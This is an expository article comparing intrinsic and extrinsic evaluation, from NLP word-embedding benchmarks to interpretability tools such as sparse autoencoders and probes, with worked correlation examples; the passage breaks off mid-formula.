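# Judging interpretability tools: lessons from intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation in natural language processing

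## Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation, and the tools to be judged

Interpretability is AI research that tries to work out what goes on inside a trained model. A neural network stores what it has learned as a very large collection of numbers. An interpretability tool turns some of them into something a person can read, such as a description of what one part of the network responds to or a list of the words that most influenced an answer. Intrinsic evaluation judges a tool by its own measured properties, such as how readable its output is, without applying it to a task. Extrinsic evaluation judges a tool by how much it improves the result of a downstream task, which is a task someone uses the tool for, such as finding out why a model gives a wrong answer.

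The two terms come from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Galliers and Spärck Jones defined them in *Evaluating natural language processing systems* (1993), a report for the Cambridge Computer Laboratory that was followed by a book in 1995. Intrinsic criteria relate to a system's objective, and extrinsic criteria relate to its function, meaning "its role in relation to its setup's purpose". A setup is the system together with the people and surroundings in which it works. *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a workshop report on a later talk by Spärck Jones, reprints their example from machine translation. The quality of the translated text is an intrinsic criterion, and the ease with which human editors can correct it is an extrinsic one.

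Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, give a fuller example. Suppose a search engine has a component that breaks each sentence into who did what to what, so that a search for when Edison patented the light bulb can return a document that mentions Edison's patent. For an intrinsic evaluation, the developers write an answer key for some test sentences and count how often the component's output matches it. For an extrinsic evaluation, they write questions for the whole search engine, run it with and without the component, and compare the answers. They can also measure how quickly real users find what they want, or release the product and watch how people use it, though by then they have lost most experimental control. Each step takes more effort than the one before. Resnik and Lin observe that intrinsic evaluations tend to be automatic, while extrinsic ones are hard to run without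 human subjects. This largely explains why intrinsic scores are so common.

Whether an evaluation is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on what is being tested. Researchers can test a word embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a word, by feeding it to a part-of-speech tagger, a program that marks each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, and measuring the tagger's accuracy. *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods* (Bakarov, 2018) lists this among the extrinsic tests of an embedding. But for a company that builds the tagger into a grammar checker, the same accuracy figure is intrinsic, because it describes one component and the company still has to find out whether the checker catches more mistakes. Anyone who calls a result extrinsic therefore has to name the task, and an improvement in one component may not improve the system that uses it.

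*Intrinsic versus Extrinsic Evaluations of Parsing Systems* (Mollá and Hutchinson, 2003) reports a case in which most of one parser's lead on an intrinsic test disappeared on an extrinsic one. Parsers are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and the paper compares two of them, Conexor and Link Grammar. The intrinsic test used 500 sentences with hand-marked grammatical relations. On average, 74.6% of the relations Conexor reported were correct, against 54.6% for Link Grammar, and Conexor also found more of the true ones. For the extrinsic test, Mollá and Hutchinson put each parser inside a program that answers questions from Unix manual pages. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, Conexor got 0.177 and Link Grammar 0.150, but Link Grammar's score rose to 0.183 when it supplied all its candidate analyses instead of only the best one. The test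 had just 26 questions, too few to settle which parser was better. The gap may have shrunk because the question-answering program followed chains of grammatical links, and so recovered information that the intrinsic test had not credited to either parser.

The problem is worst for systems that have no single task. Spärck Jones (1994), in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*, argued that intrinsic evaluation is of limited value for such generic systems, and that establishing their merits takes extensive extrinsic evaluation in a variety of settings. Walter (1998), reviewing the book *Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems*, disagreed, arguing that a careful study of a generic system on its own could reveal its limits, and so the classes of task it would suit. Spärck Jones kept to her view in *Automatic language and information processing* (2001), where she advised, "Don't look at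 the system, look at its role". She discussed speech recognition, where the standard score is the word error rate, the share of words that a transcript gets wrong. Developers tried to lower this rate on the assumption that a better transcript improves whatever uses it. Yet a program that searches recordings normally discards word order and small words like "the", so errors in those don't affect it.

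### Word embeddings and the similarity benchmark

Word embeddings are generic in this sense, since the same vectors can be used in a tagger, a translator or a search engine. They are based on linguists' observation in the 1950s that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with *ongchoi*, a word few English readers know. Someone who sees it next to "sauteed with garlic" and "over rice", where spinach also appears, will guess that it is a leafy vegetable. The simplest embedding of a word lists how often each other word occurs near it. Later methods such as word2vec, a software package from 2013, learn much shorter vectors, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers. Training moves a word's vector towards those of its neighbours in the text and away from those of randomly chosen words.

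The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors v and w with N entries each,

cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / (|v| |w|), with n = N,

where |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Dividing by the lengths matters because frequent words have larger counts, and would otherwise look similar to everything. Jurafsky and Martin count how often three words occur near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia, and get (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". The cosine of "information" with "digital" comes to 0.996, and with "cherry" to 0.018.

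A word-similarity benchmark compares such cosines with human ratings. Its makers choose pairs of words, ask people to rate each pair, and average the ratings. A researcher then computes the cosine for each pair in a new embedding and checks whether the pairs that people rated highest also have the highest cosines. For *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) paid 500 native English speakers to rate 999 pairs. On a scale from 0 to 10, "vanish" and "disappear" scored 9.8, "muscle" and "bone" 3.65, and "hole" and "agreement" 0.3. In the older and more popular WordSim-353, the instructions described a 10 as "VERY closely related", and "coffee" and "cup" were rated higher than "car" and "train".

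This evaluation is purely intrinsic. It takes minutes, needs no other program, and gives one number per embedding. Later studies found that it was a poor predictor of how well an embedding would work in most downstream tasks.

### Comparing two rankings

This number is usually a rank correlation, which measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the same items. Because it uses only the order, it can compare human ratings from 0 to 10 with cosines from −1 to 1. It can also measure whether ranking a set of tools by an intrinsic score gives a similar order to ranking them by their results in a task.

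Spearman's coefficient works from the differences in rank. If item i stands dᵢ places apart in the two orders, and there are n items with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's coefficient works from pairs of items. Count the pairs that both scores put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D). Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ both equal 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and nearly 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose people and an embedding order five word pairs the same way, except that they swap the top two. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so ρ is 0.9. The two orders agree on nine of the ten possible comparisons and disagree on one, so τ is 0.8. Kendall's τ is often the lower of the two, so the coefficients are not interchangeable. It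 is also easier to interpret, because a τ of 0.3 means that the two scores agree on 65% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. A variant, τ_b, corrects for ties.

A model's correlation with human ratings should be compared with how well the raters agree with each other. Hill and colleagues cite an embedding from 2012 that reached a Spearman correlation of 0.713 with the WordSim-353 ratings, while the average agreement between two human raters was only 0.611. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because its score is measured against an average over many raters, which is steadier than one person's ratings and so easier to match. Even so, a benchmark on which models have passed the level of human agreement has little room left to distinguish a good embedding from a better one.

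### Tools for looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers also work with vectors, but theirs come from inside a running model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector, called an activation, for each token (a word or part of a word). The activation holds what the model has computed so far, in a form that people can't read directly.

A probe is the simplest tool for reading a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from texts they have already labelled, for instance as positive or negative reviews, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A probe can detect only the property that researchers chose and labelled in advance.

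Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction will stand for one recognisable concept. The entries of the dictionary are latents. In the basic design, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe, an encoder turns the activation x into a long list h that records how strongly each latent is active, and a decoder turns h back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

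h = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The columns of D are the directions. Training adjusts all of these to make the following sum small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the entries of h, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active. The directions are fixed at length 1 because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the entries of h smaller and the directions longer. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents, with 20 to 1,000 active at a time.

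Steering turns such a direction into a control. Instead of reading the activation, researchers add a vector to it while the model runs, and watch how the output changes. In the version that Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, use, the new activation is

x + αm·v,

where v is the direction of one latent, m is a typical scale for it, such as its highest observed activation, and α is a strength that the researcher sets. With a latent for cake, the model should start writing about cake.

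Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against such a list. They score it in other ways, four of which are common. The first is the number of active latents per token, written L₀. Fewer is better, because a person can then look at them all. The second is the reconstruction error from the training objective.

The third, loss recovered, is a measure of how much of the model's ability survives when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activation. Let A be the intact model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next token. Let B be its loss when it runs on x̂ instead of x, and Z its loss when zeros replace the activation altogether. Then

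loss recovered = (Z − B) / (Z − A).

With losses of 2.0 for the intact model, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10.0 with zeros, the SAE recovers 95%.

The fourth is the automated interpretability score, which is meant to measure readability. A language model receives texts that activate a latent and writes a description of the latent. It then uses the description to predict which texts in a new, mixed set activate the latent and which do not. The score is the share of correct predictions.

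Most work on new SAE designs has tried to improve the trade-off between the first two or three of these scores, so that an SAE reconstructs activations more faithfully with the same number of active latents. Karvonen and colleagues regard a good trade-off as necessary but not sufficient. They point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent each. Such an SAE would be a lookup table, and we would learn nothing about the model from it. The readability score guards against this to some extent, but it too is measured without using the SAE for any task.

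### Three levels of evaluation

Interpretability got its own version of the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation in 2017, before SAEs for language models existed. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) started from the principle that an evaluation "should match the claimed contribution" and divided evaluations into three levels.

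Application-grounded evaluation tests a tool with its intended users on its intended task. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the example of a system that helps doctors with diagnosis. Evaluators would have doctors use it and compare their results with a reasonable baseline, meaning a simpler alternative. One demanding standard, which *Explain To Decide* (2023) mentions in its account of the scheme, is how well human-written explanations help other people with the same task.

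Human-grounded evaluation still uses human subjects but simplifies the task, often enough that lay volunteers can do it. The volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict a model's output, or say how an input would have to change for the output to change. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. Instead, the researcher computes a score from a formal definition of interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow this when a method is still immature, or when experiments on people would be unethical or impractical.

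In the older vocabulary, the application-grounded level is extrinsic and the functionally-grounded level is intrinsic. Human-grounded tests are harder to place, because the volunteers use the explanation to do a task, but the task has no practical purpose outside the test. All four SAE scores belong to the functionally-grounded level, although the automated interpretability score comes close to a human-grounded prediction test, with a language model replacing the volunteers.

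Researchers use some levels of evaluation more than others. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods that explain language models after training, reported that application-grounded evaluation was rare in its field because it takes a long time and its results apply to only one application. These are good reasons to use an easily computed score as a proxy metric for usefulness, but they are not evidence that the proxy works. Researchers can test the proxy by ranking tools by score and again by results, then comparing the rankings, as Wang and colleagues did for SAEs and steering. The question of whether a better score means a more useful tool applies to all other tools and uses as well.

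## What the word-embedding studies found

From 2015 onwards, several research groups compared embeddings' scores on benchmarks such as WordSim-353 with their performance on downstream tasks. Some benchmarks predicted performance on some tasks well, but none did so for every task, and most predicted little or nothing for one common group of tasks.

### Six embeddings, 14 datasets and two tasks

*Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings* (Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues, 2015) compared six ways of making an embedding. Two of them, CBOW (one of the two methods in word2vec) and C&W, learn vectors by predicting a word from the words around it. The other four, GloVe, TSCCA, Hellinger PCA and random projection, compress a table of how often words occur near each other. All six embeddings had 50 numbers per word. They were built from Wikipedia snapshots only a few months apart, so differences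 in the training text can't explain much of the difference in their results.

The 14 intrinsic datasets were of four kinds. Relatedness datasets, such as WordSim-353, compare cosines with human ratings. Analogy datasets test whether the vectors can be used to find, for example, the word that goes with "Japan" as "Paris" goes with "France". Categorization datasets test whether a clustering program can sort the vectors into groups such as foods and drinks. Selectional preference datasets test whether the vectors reflect which nouns suit a verb, for instance that "people" is a typical subject of "eat" but not a typical object. CBOW had the best score on 10 of the 14 datasets, and random projection had the worst on 13. But the datasets overlap, and six of CBOW's ten wins come from WordSim-353, one set of analogy questions, and subsets of those two.

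For the extrinsic tests, Schnabel and colleagues chose one task that should depend mostly on grammar and one that should depend mostly on meaning. The grammar task was noun phrase chunking, marking where each noun phrase in a sentence begins and ends. The meaning task was sentiment analysis, here deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Both results are F1 scores, which combine the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

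| Embedding | Average of 14 intrinsic scores | Chunking F1 | Sentiment F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 58.6 | 93.93 | 75.78 |
| GloVe | 53.4 | 93.93 | 74.87 |
| TSCCA | 44.2 | 94.09 | 75.02 |
| C&W | 43.0 | 94.12 | 72.37 |
| Hellinger PCA | 23.1 | 93.96 | 69.45 |
| Random projection | 16.2 | 93.90 | 62.95 |
| No embedding | – | 93.78 | 88.90 |

The six embeddings rank in almost the same order on the intrinsic average as on sentiment analysis. Only GloVe and TSCCA change places, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.94. The correlation between the intrinsic average and chunking is about 0.06. C&W ranked fourth on the intrinsic average but was the best embedding for chunking, with a statistically significant lead over every rival except TSCCA.

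The bottom row of the table matters as much as the order of the others. In chunking, every embedding improved on the program without one, but only by 0.12 to 0.34 points, so a developer who picked the worst embedding instead of the best would have lost just 0.22 points. In sentiment analysis, the embeddings differed by almost 13 points, but a plain bag of words, which counts how often each word appears in the review, scored 13 points more than the best of them. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the program added up the vectors of all the words in a review and so had only 50 numbers to work with, while the bag of words kept a separate count for every word. Even so, someone who compared the embeddings only with each other would have chosen CBOW and missed the better method.

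Schnabel and colleagues collected new human judgements to test whether poor ratings in the old benchmarks could explain the intrinsic scores. They chose 100 query words, balanced between common and rare, abstract and concrete, and different parts of speech. For each word, they took the nearest, 5th nearest and 50th nearest neighbours in each embedding. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then picked the candidate closest in meaning to the query word. For "skillfully", the candidates were "expertly" from CBOW, GloVe and TSCCA, and "swiftly", "cleverly" and "pointedly" from the other three. The workers' choices ranked the six embeddings in the same overall order as the intrinsic average. So the benchmarks did measure how well an embedding matches people's sense of which words are similar, but chunking depended on something else.

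Even among intrinsic tests, the ranking of the embeddings depended on the details of the test. CBOW's advantage was greatest for nearest neighbours, and GloVe did better for 50th-nearest neighbours. Schnabel and colleagues also devised an intruder test, in which workers saw a query word, its two nearest neighbours and a fourth word from further away, and had to spot the odd one out. In one example the four words were "finally", "eventually", "immediately" and "put". With all six embeddings, workers did better than the 25% expected from guessing. TSCCA scored slightly higher than the others, but its lead over CBOW and GloVe was within the margin of error. When workers had compared neighbours directly, they had clearly preferred CBOW to TSCCA.

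Schnabel and colleagues also advised against replacing intrinsic scores with a ranking on any single downstream task. Chunking and sentiment analysis favored different embeddings, so neither task can measure general quality. The researchers recommended comparing embeddings for a specific purpose and, if that purpose is good performance on one task, training the embedding for that task.

### Nine window sizes and three tagging tasks

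Six embeddings and two tasks are too few to show how often an intrinsic score misleads. Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, used more benchmarks and calculated the correlations. They trained all their embeddings with skip-gram, the other method in word2vec, on 3.8 billion words of text. They varied only the context window, the number of words on each side that count as a word's neighbours, and tried nine sizes from 1 to 30. In the sentence "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", a window of 1 around "discovers" includes "scientist" and "star", and a wider one also includes "telescope".

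Chiu and colleagues tested each embedding on three tasks that involve labelling the words of a text: part-of-speech tagging, chunking (on the CoNLL 2000 dataset), and named entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organizations. A small neural network took five words at a time as input and predicted a label. The researchers kept the word vectors fixed during training, because adjusting them could have hidden the differences between the embeddings.

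One of their correlations is easy to check by hand. The table below gives the WordSim-353 and chunking F1 scores for each window size, with their ranks from best to worst.

| Window | WordSim-353 | Rank | Chunking | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6211 | 9 | 0.9143 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 0.6524 | 8 | 0.9070 | 2 | 36 |
| 4 | 0.6658 | 7 | 0.9058 | 3 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.6732 | 6 | 0.9052 | 4 | 4 |
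| 8 | 0.6839 | 5 | 0.8982 | 5 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.6991 | 3 | 0.8821 | 6 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.6994 | 2 | 0.8761 | 7 | 25 |
| 25 | 0.7002 | 1 | 0.8694 | 8 | 49 |
| 30 | 0.6981 | 4 | 0.8604 | 9 | 25 |

The last column adds up to 228. With n = 9, Spearman's formula gives

ρ = 1 − (6 × 228) / (9 × 80) = 1 − 1.9 = −0.90.

The two rankings are nearly opposite. A developer who chose the window size by its WordSim-353 score would pick 25 and get a chunking score of 0.869, whereas a window of 1 would give 0.914. The same choice would raise the error rate in part-of-speech tagging from 3.1% to 4.4%.

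WordSim-353 was one of six benchmarks, out of eight, that had negative correlations with all three tasks, so choosing among these embeddings at random would have been better than following any of the six. The exceptions were MTurk-771, with weak positive correlations of 0.27 to 0.37, and SimLex-999, with correlations of 0.85 to 1.00. Chiu and colleagues attributed SimLex's success partly to its instructions, which told raters to distinguish words that mean the same thing from words that are merely associated.

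The paper contains a few small errors. Its discussion names MTurk-287 as the second benchmark with positive correlations, but the results show MTurk-771. The row of correlations for the Rare Word benchmark is a copy of the row for MTurk-287, and the correlations calculated from the underlying scores are −0.42, −0.19 and −0.40. The correlation between the YP-130 benchmark and part-of-speech tagging should be −0.88, not −0.50. These errors don't change the count of six out of eight.

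The design is a bigger problem than the slips. The nine embeddings differ only in window size, and most of the scores rise or fall fairly steadily as the window widens. Any two such scores will have a correlation near 1 or −1, whatever the reason for the trend. The −0.90 above therefore mostly reflects the fact that wider windows raise WordSim-353 scores and lower chunking scores. SimLex's correlation of 1.00 with chunking is no more impressive. Chunking scores fell at every step from window 1 to window 30, so 1 divided by the window size would have predicted them perfectly too.

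Some of the differences between the embeddings are also tiny. Tagging accuracy ranged only from 0.953 to 0.969. In named entity recognition, four of the nine embeddings scored between 0.8473 and 0.8475, and a different random start to training could easily have reordered them. The three tasks are all of one type, labelling words one at a time, in which a word's grammatical role probably matters more than its topic.

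Chiu and colleagues showed that the usual assumption, that similarity benchmarks can be used to choose embeddings for applications, can fail badly. They varied a setting that every word2vec user has to choose, and most benchmarks favored values that did worse on three standard tasks. This result is enough to refute the assumption as a general rule, but not to establish how the benchmarks would do with other embeddings or tasks, or to recommend SimLex as the exception.

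### Intrinsic scores designed to predict usefulness

To improve on existing intrinsic scores, Tsvetkov, Faruqui and colleagues (2015) proposed QVEC in *Evaluation of Word Vector Representations by Subspace Alignment*. QVEC replaces human similarity ratings with a table built from texts in which annotators have labeled each noun and verb with one of 41 broad categories of meaning, such as animal, food or motion. For each of 4,199 words, the table lists the share of the word's uses that fall in each category. "Duck" gets 0.31 for animal and 0.69 for motion, because people also duck under things, while "chicken" gets 0.33 for animal and 0.67 for food.

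QVEC measures how much of this table one can find in an embedding. Take one position in the vectors, say the 17th number of each word's vector, and correlate it across all the words with each of the 41 categories. Keep the highest correlation. Then do the same for every other position and add up the results:

QVEC = max r(x₁, s) + max r(x₂, s) + … + max r(x_D, s),

where xᵢ is the list of all the words' values at position i, D is the number of positions, r is a correlation, and each maximum is over the categories s. A position that matches no category adds almost nothing and costs nothing. Tsvetkov and colleagues intended this, on the grounds that a useless number in a vector does less harm to a task than a missing piece of information.

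The correlation r here is Pearson's, which uses the scores themselves and equals 1 or −1 when two sets of scores plotted against each other form a straight line. Tsvetkov and colleagues also used it to compare QVEC with downstream results. Across 21 sets of vectors with 300 numbers per word, QVEC had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy in sentiment analysis, while WordSim-353, SimLex-999 and a larger benchmark called MEN had correlations of 0.46 to 0.55.

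QVEC has two faults. Its value grows with the length of the vectors, so it can compare only embeddings of the same size, and it changes if one rotates the vectors, even though a rotation leaves every cosine the same. Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer (2016), in *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations*, fixed both with a version called QVEC-CCA. Instead of matching single positions to single categories, it looks for the weighted sum of positions and the weighted sum of categories that correlate best with each other:

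QVEC-CCA = max r(Xᵀv, Sᵀw),

where X holds the embedding and S the table of facts, with one column per word in each, and the maximum is over all possible weights v and w. They also added two grammatical tasks, part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing (working out which word in a sentence depends on which). For these they filled the table with part-of-speech categories instead of meanings. The Pearson correlations between each score and each task were as follows.

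| Score | Topic of a text | Metaphor detection | Sentiment | Part-of-speech tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.46 | −0.38 | 0.68 |
| MEN | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.55 | −0.32 | 0.51 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.20 | −0.21 |
| QVEC | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| QVEC-CCA | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

The new scores did best on the tasks that depend on meaning, and none of their correlations were negative. They predicted part-of-speech tagging much less well, even with a table made of part-of-speech categories. SimLex-999's correlation with tagging was only 0.20 here, where the embeddings differed in more than window size, compared with 0.98 in Chiu and colleagues' experiment. WordSim-353 had a negative correlation with tagging but the highest correlation with parsing in the results table, though both tasks are about grammar. When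 Tsvetkov and colleagues combined meanings and parts of speech in one table of facts, QVEC-CCA's correlation with parsing rose to 0.63, still slightly below that of WordSim-353.

QVEC's headline result also comes from the vector size at which it worked best. The 2015 paper reports rank correlations with sentiment analysis for six sizes, including 0.32 at 50 numbers per word, 0.78 at 300 and 0.60 at 1,000. The 21 sets of vectors also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because 15 of them come from just five methods, each used three times.

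An embedding's QVEC score could also rise without the embedding becoming much more useful. Some of the 2015 embeddings had gone through an extra step that used WordNet, a hand-made dictionary of word meanings, to pull related words closer together. QVEC's categories also come from WordNet. After this step, GloVe's QVEC score rose from 34.4 to 42.1, the highest of all the embeddings, but its accuracy in sentiment analysis rose only from 79.4% to 79.6%.

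Ammar, Mulcaire and colleagues (2016), in *Massively Multilingual Word Embeddings*, adapted both scores to embeddings that cover several languages. They tested 17 embeddings for English, Italian and Danish, and the multilingual QVEC-CCA had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy in sorting news articles by topic. Its correlation with parsing was 0.27, lower than the 0.44 of the multilingual QVEC, which it was meant to improve on. The existing benchmarks did worse. Word similarity across languages had correlations of 0.39 with topic sorting and 0.01 with parsing. Word translation, which tests whether a word's nearest neighbour in the other language is its translation, had correlations of 0.07 and −0.29. Most of the 17 embeddings were variants of one method, so the correlations could be quite different for another collection.

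*Automated Generation of Multilingual Clusters for the Evaluation of Distributed Representations* (Blair, Merhav and Barry, 2016) adapts the intruder test to run without people. Its dataset, WikiSem500, comes from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. A program picks members of one class, such as the mobile operating systems Android, iOS and Windows Phone, and adds an outsider, such as the app Periscope. An embedding passes if the outsider's vector is the least similar to the rest. The English version has 500 groups and 2,816 tests.

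Blair and colleagues ran WikiSem500 on the six embeddings from Schnabel and colleagues' study and compared its scores with the published task results. The Pearson correlation with sentiment analysis was above 0.97. The correlation with chunking was weak or absent, which Blair and colleagues expected because WikiSem500's word groups differ in meaning, not grammar. A high correlation with sentiment analysis was easy to reach on these six embeddings. The simple average of the 14 older intrinsic scores already has a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with it. Two of the embeddings, random projection and Hellinger PCA, did poorly on both the intrinsic tests and sentiment analysis, and any reasonable test of word meaning would rank them at the bottom.

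### Wider comparisons

The results so far suggested that intrinsic scores for word meaning predicted performance on tasks that depend on meaning, but not on word labelling. However, each study had used few embeddings or few tasks. In *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance*, Rogers, Hosur Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky (2018) objected that Chiu and colleagues had only nine data points and that researchers had kept using the same labelling tasks. Rogers and colleagues evaluated 60 embeddings, made with three methods, four definitions of context and five vector sizes, on eight tasks.

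Rogers and colleagues found that performance on part-of-speech tagging, chunking and named entity recognition had low correlations with every intrinsic benchmark they tried, including SimLex-999. The other five tasks did correlate with the benchmarks: sentiment analysis of single sentences, sentiment analysis of whole reviews, telling opinion from plot summary, classifying how two nouns in a sentence are related, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Rogers and colleagues concluded that the traditional benchmarks were useful after all for some tasks, though the benchmarks themselves did not show which tasks or why.

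Rogers and colleagues' study is better evidence than Chiu and colleagues' comparison of nine window sizes. Chiu and colleagues had tested similarity benchmarks on the tasks where the benchmarks do worst, so their results alone might have made the benchmarks seem worthless. The two studies don't contradict each other. Rogers and colleagues' embeddings varied in many ways, but all those with an ordinary context window used a window size of 2, so they didn't vary in the setting that had produced the strongly negative correlations. Some of the positive correlations could also come from vector size, if longer vectors improve results on both benchmarks and tasks.

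*Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar objection to the study by Chiu and colleagues. It argues that people rarely choose between embeddings that differ only in window size, so a conclusion drawn from such a set may be biased. The paper instead uses 16 embeddings. Six came from different methods trained on the same text, two were ready-made downloads, and the other eight were adjusted copies of those eight. It tests them on the usual three labelling tasks, sentiment analysis, and English-to-French translation.

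Again, no intrinsic score correlated highly with any of the labelling tasks. Analogy questions best predicted performance on sentiment analysis, and similarity benchmarks were better for translation, perhaps because a translator has to match individual words. Wang and colleagues found larger benchmarks more consistent than small ones, and recommended using similarity, analogy and categorization tests together. They judged QVEC and outlier tests such as WikiSem500 to be poor evaluators. These two had shown the strongest correlations in the papers that introduced them, but neither did as well with a new set of embeddings.

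The studies support a narrower claim than the title of Chiu and colleagues' paper. Whether an intrinsic score predicts usefulness depends on which score is paired with which task. Similarity and analogy benchmarks help predict how well an embedding will do in sentiment analysis or topic sorting, but are of very little help for word labelling. The type of task is only a rough guide. For parsing, WordSim-353 had a correlation of 0.68 in one study, while a multilingual similarity benchmark had a correlation of 0.01 in another. The set of embeddings must matter too, since the correlation for SimLex-999 went from 0.98 to 0.20 on the same kind of tagging. A correlation from one study is therefore weak evidence for a new task or a new family of embeddings.

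Even within sentiment analysis, the ranking of embeddings can depend on the network that uses them. Wang and colleagues classified the same collection of film reviews with a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, and a convolutional network, which looks at short stretches of words. Dict2vec, an embedding trained partly on dictionary definitions, scored 62.7 with the recurrent network, the worst of the six main embeddings. With the convolutional network it scored 88.9 and came second, while CBOW fell from first place to fifth. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.2, so an intrinsic score that predicted one well would have predicted the other badly. Training was short, and a longer run might have narrowed the differences between embeddings with the recurrent network. But a developer using that network and training schedule would have needed a different embedding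 from a colleague using the convolutional network on the same reviews.

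## Why good scores did not carry over to use

The causes of the weak and unstable correlations lie in the benchmarks, in the programs that use the vectors, and in how researchers compared embeddings. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016) listed most of them in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, and other experiments tested a few directly. Similar failures appear in other fields that score what a model has learned, including work with probes.

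### Rewarding the wrong property

WordSim-353 mixes words that mean nearly the same thing, such as "stair" and "staircase", with words that are related because they come up in the same passages but mean different things, such as "rain" and "storm". As a result, "coffee" and "cup" score higher than "car" and "train". An embedding can do well on such a benchmark by placing words from the same topic close together.

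Wide context windows tend to give associated words similar vectors. With a window of 25 words, "rain" and "storm" share many neighbours because both occur in passages about the weather. With a window of 1, a word's neighbours are mostly the words that can grammatically appear next to it, so verbs end up with vectors close to those of other verbs, and adjectives close to those of other adjectives. This probably explains why wider windows raised WordSim-353 scores and lowered chunking scores in Chiu and colleagues' experiment. Narrow windows did better on SimLex-999, whose raters had to disregard mere association.

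The benchmarks also assume one meaning per word. WordSim-353 rates "bank" and "money" 8.5 out of 10, so an embedding scores lower if its vector for "bank" mostly reflects river banks.

Testing for similarity instead of relatedness does not solve the problem, since Rogers and colleagues found that SimLex-999 scores did not predict performance on word labelling either. Faruqui and colleagues point out that it is unclear which of the two relations an embedding should capture. *Just Rank* (2022) adds that similarity benchmarks use pairs from every level of similarity. It proposes a score called EvalRank that considers only highly similar pairs, and reports that this suits applications better, based on tests with more than 60 models and 10 downstream tasks.

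### Word frequency in the cosine

A score can also pick up something nobody meant to measure. The cosine ignores the lengths of the vectors, but their directions still depend on how frequent the words are. Faruqui and colleagues cite a measurement by Schnabel and colleagues, who ranked words from most to least frequent and looked at the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each. The average rank of those neighbours was roughly

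1000 × (rank of the word)^0.17.

This comes to about 2,200 for the 100th most frequent word and 4,800 for the 10,000th. Common words tend to have common neighbours, so two words of similar frequency get a higher cosine than their meanings justify. Some vectors, called hubs, are close to a very large number of others. Bakarov describes them as the vectors of very frequent words and warns that they probably add noise to any evaluation that uses cosines.

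The average rank of a word's neighbours doubles only when the word is about 60 times further down the list, so the trend is gentle. Faruqui and colleagues give no example of an embedding that rose or fell in a ranking because of frequency. The flaw exists, but nobody has shown that it accounts for much of the gap between benchmark scores and task performance.

### Programs that adjust the vectors

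Similarity benchmarks use the cosines exactly as the embedding gives them. Most downstream programs instead train a network on top of the vectors, and its first step is usually to multiply each vector by a matrix of learned weights. This step can undo some of the differences that change a benchmark score.

Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2018), in *Uncovering divergent linguistic information in word embeddings*, demonstrated this with a transformation that uses no new data. Let X be an embedding with one row per word. The table of similarities between all pairs of words is XXᵀ. There is also a second-order similarity, by which two words are alike if they are similar to the same other words, and its table is (XXᵀ)². To move between the two, factor XᵀX into QΛQᵀ, where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions and Λ holds a number for each direction that grows with how far the vectors extend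 along it. Then replace X with

X′ = XQΛᵅ.

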